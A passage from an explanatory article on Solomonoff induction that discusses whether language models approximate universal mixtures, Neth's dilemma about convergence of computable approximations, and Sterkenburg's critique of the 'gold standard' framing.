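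Later work disputes how far this result extends to language models. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) points out that a language model, combined with the pseudorandom generator that selects its words, is a Turing machine. That is true of any program, so it does little to show that the model approximates a mixture over all programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the algorithmic structure in the 2024 experiment came from the random programs, and that the training was ordinary. More computation brings a network closer to the distribution of its training data without making that distribution a mixture over programs.

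Li and Teng add a result that fits this objection. They consider an approximation whose total relative entropy from the mixture is η nats, and prove that its total squared error is at most η higher than the mixture's, on average over sources drawn according to the weights. The approximation can still do very badly on individual sources. If a family of sources makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the bound for that family contains the term η/λ. Good forecasts for a rare kind of source may therefore require including more of it in training, which means deciding in advance which sources matter.

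### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that universal induction depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that no program can compute its forecasts. Defenders usually answer the first objection by pointing out that any two universal mixtures dominate each other, so their forecasts agree in the long run with probability 1 on data from a computable source. They usually answer the second by saying that programs can approximate the forecasts. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders cannot rely on both replies because, as Sterkenburg summarizes the argument, two computable approximations need not converge to the same forecasts.

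Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, and another predictor may learn that sequence. For example, on strictly alternating tosses, the forecasts of Laplace's rule approach 1/2 while those of the depth-1 context tree approach certainty, so more data will not make the two agree.

A defender could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. But then all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences, which is an assumption beyond computability. A defender could also say that the forecaster's real prior is the ideal mixture and that the approximation is just a tool for calculating with it. This restores convergence for the prior but not for the forecasts that anyone announces. It is also unclear what would make it true that a person or machine has a prior that no program can compute.

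If two approximations both give the source positive weight, their forecasts converge with probability 1, so the dilemma doesn't mean that approximations usually disagree. For mixtures with limits on length and time, this condition requires the source to have a program within the limits on both machines. One can therefore still reply that the forecasts converge, but that reply needs a stronger assumption than computability.

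Sterkenburg goes further and argues that any computable method counts as an approximation of some universal mixture. To make Laplace's rule qualify, for example, we can design a universal machine that runs Laplace's rule directly and imitates every other machine only after a preamble longer than the length limit. Within that limit, the approximation consists of Laplace's rule alone. The advice to approximate a universal mixture therefore doesn't exclude any computable method unless we first specify which machines are acceptable.

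### The gold standard

In 1997, Solomonoff replied to the problem of computability by calling algorithmic probability a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems. Hutter uses the same phrase for AIXI and compares AIXI to minimax, the method of choosing the best move in a game by assuming the opponent also plays perfectly. No computer can carry out minimax for a whole game of chess, but chess programs improved by approximating it.

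The analogy is weaker than it looks, because each chess position has exactly one minimax value, whereas there are infinitely many universal mixtures, and on short data they can give almost any forecast. We also can't use the ideal to choose between two practical predictors. We can compare their log loss on the same data, but that comparison doesn't involve a universal mixture. Sterkenburg concludes that we get little more from the ideal than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and recommends studying the assumptions that every practical method makes.

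*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, which Hutter co-wrote, contains the best reply to the charge that anything counts as an approximation. It bases the choice of machine on the information the forecaster has. For an AI program that works through a command line, the machine would include the available commands, the connected storage and the program's own code. We could then no longer choose a machine after the fact to favor a particular method. Another predictor could do better than the mixture only to the extent that its code contained information about the data that the forecaster lacked. But this result is about the ideal mixture, and we can't use it to determine which sources a version with limited time will miss.

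The ideal has still been a useful source of designs. Grau-Moya and colleagues derived their training data from it, and mixtures over programs of limited length and running time keep its regret bound for each of those programs. Context tree weighting instead came from work on data compression by Willems and colleagues, and it is fast because its class leaves out most computable sources.
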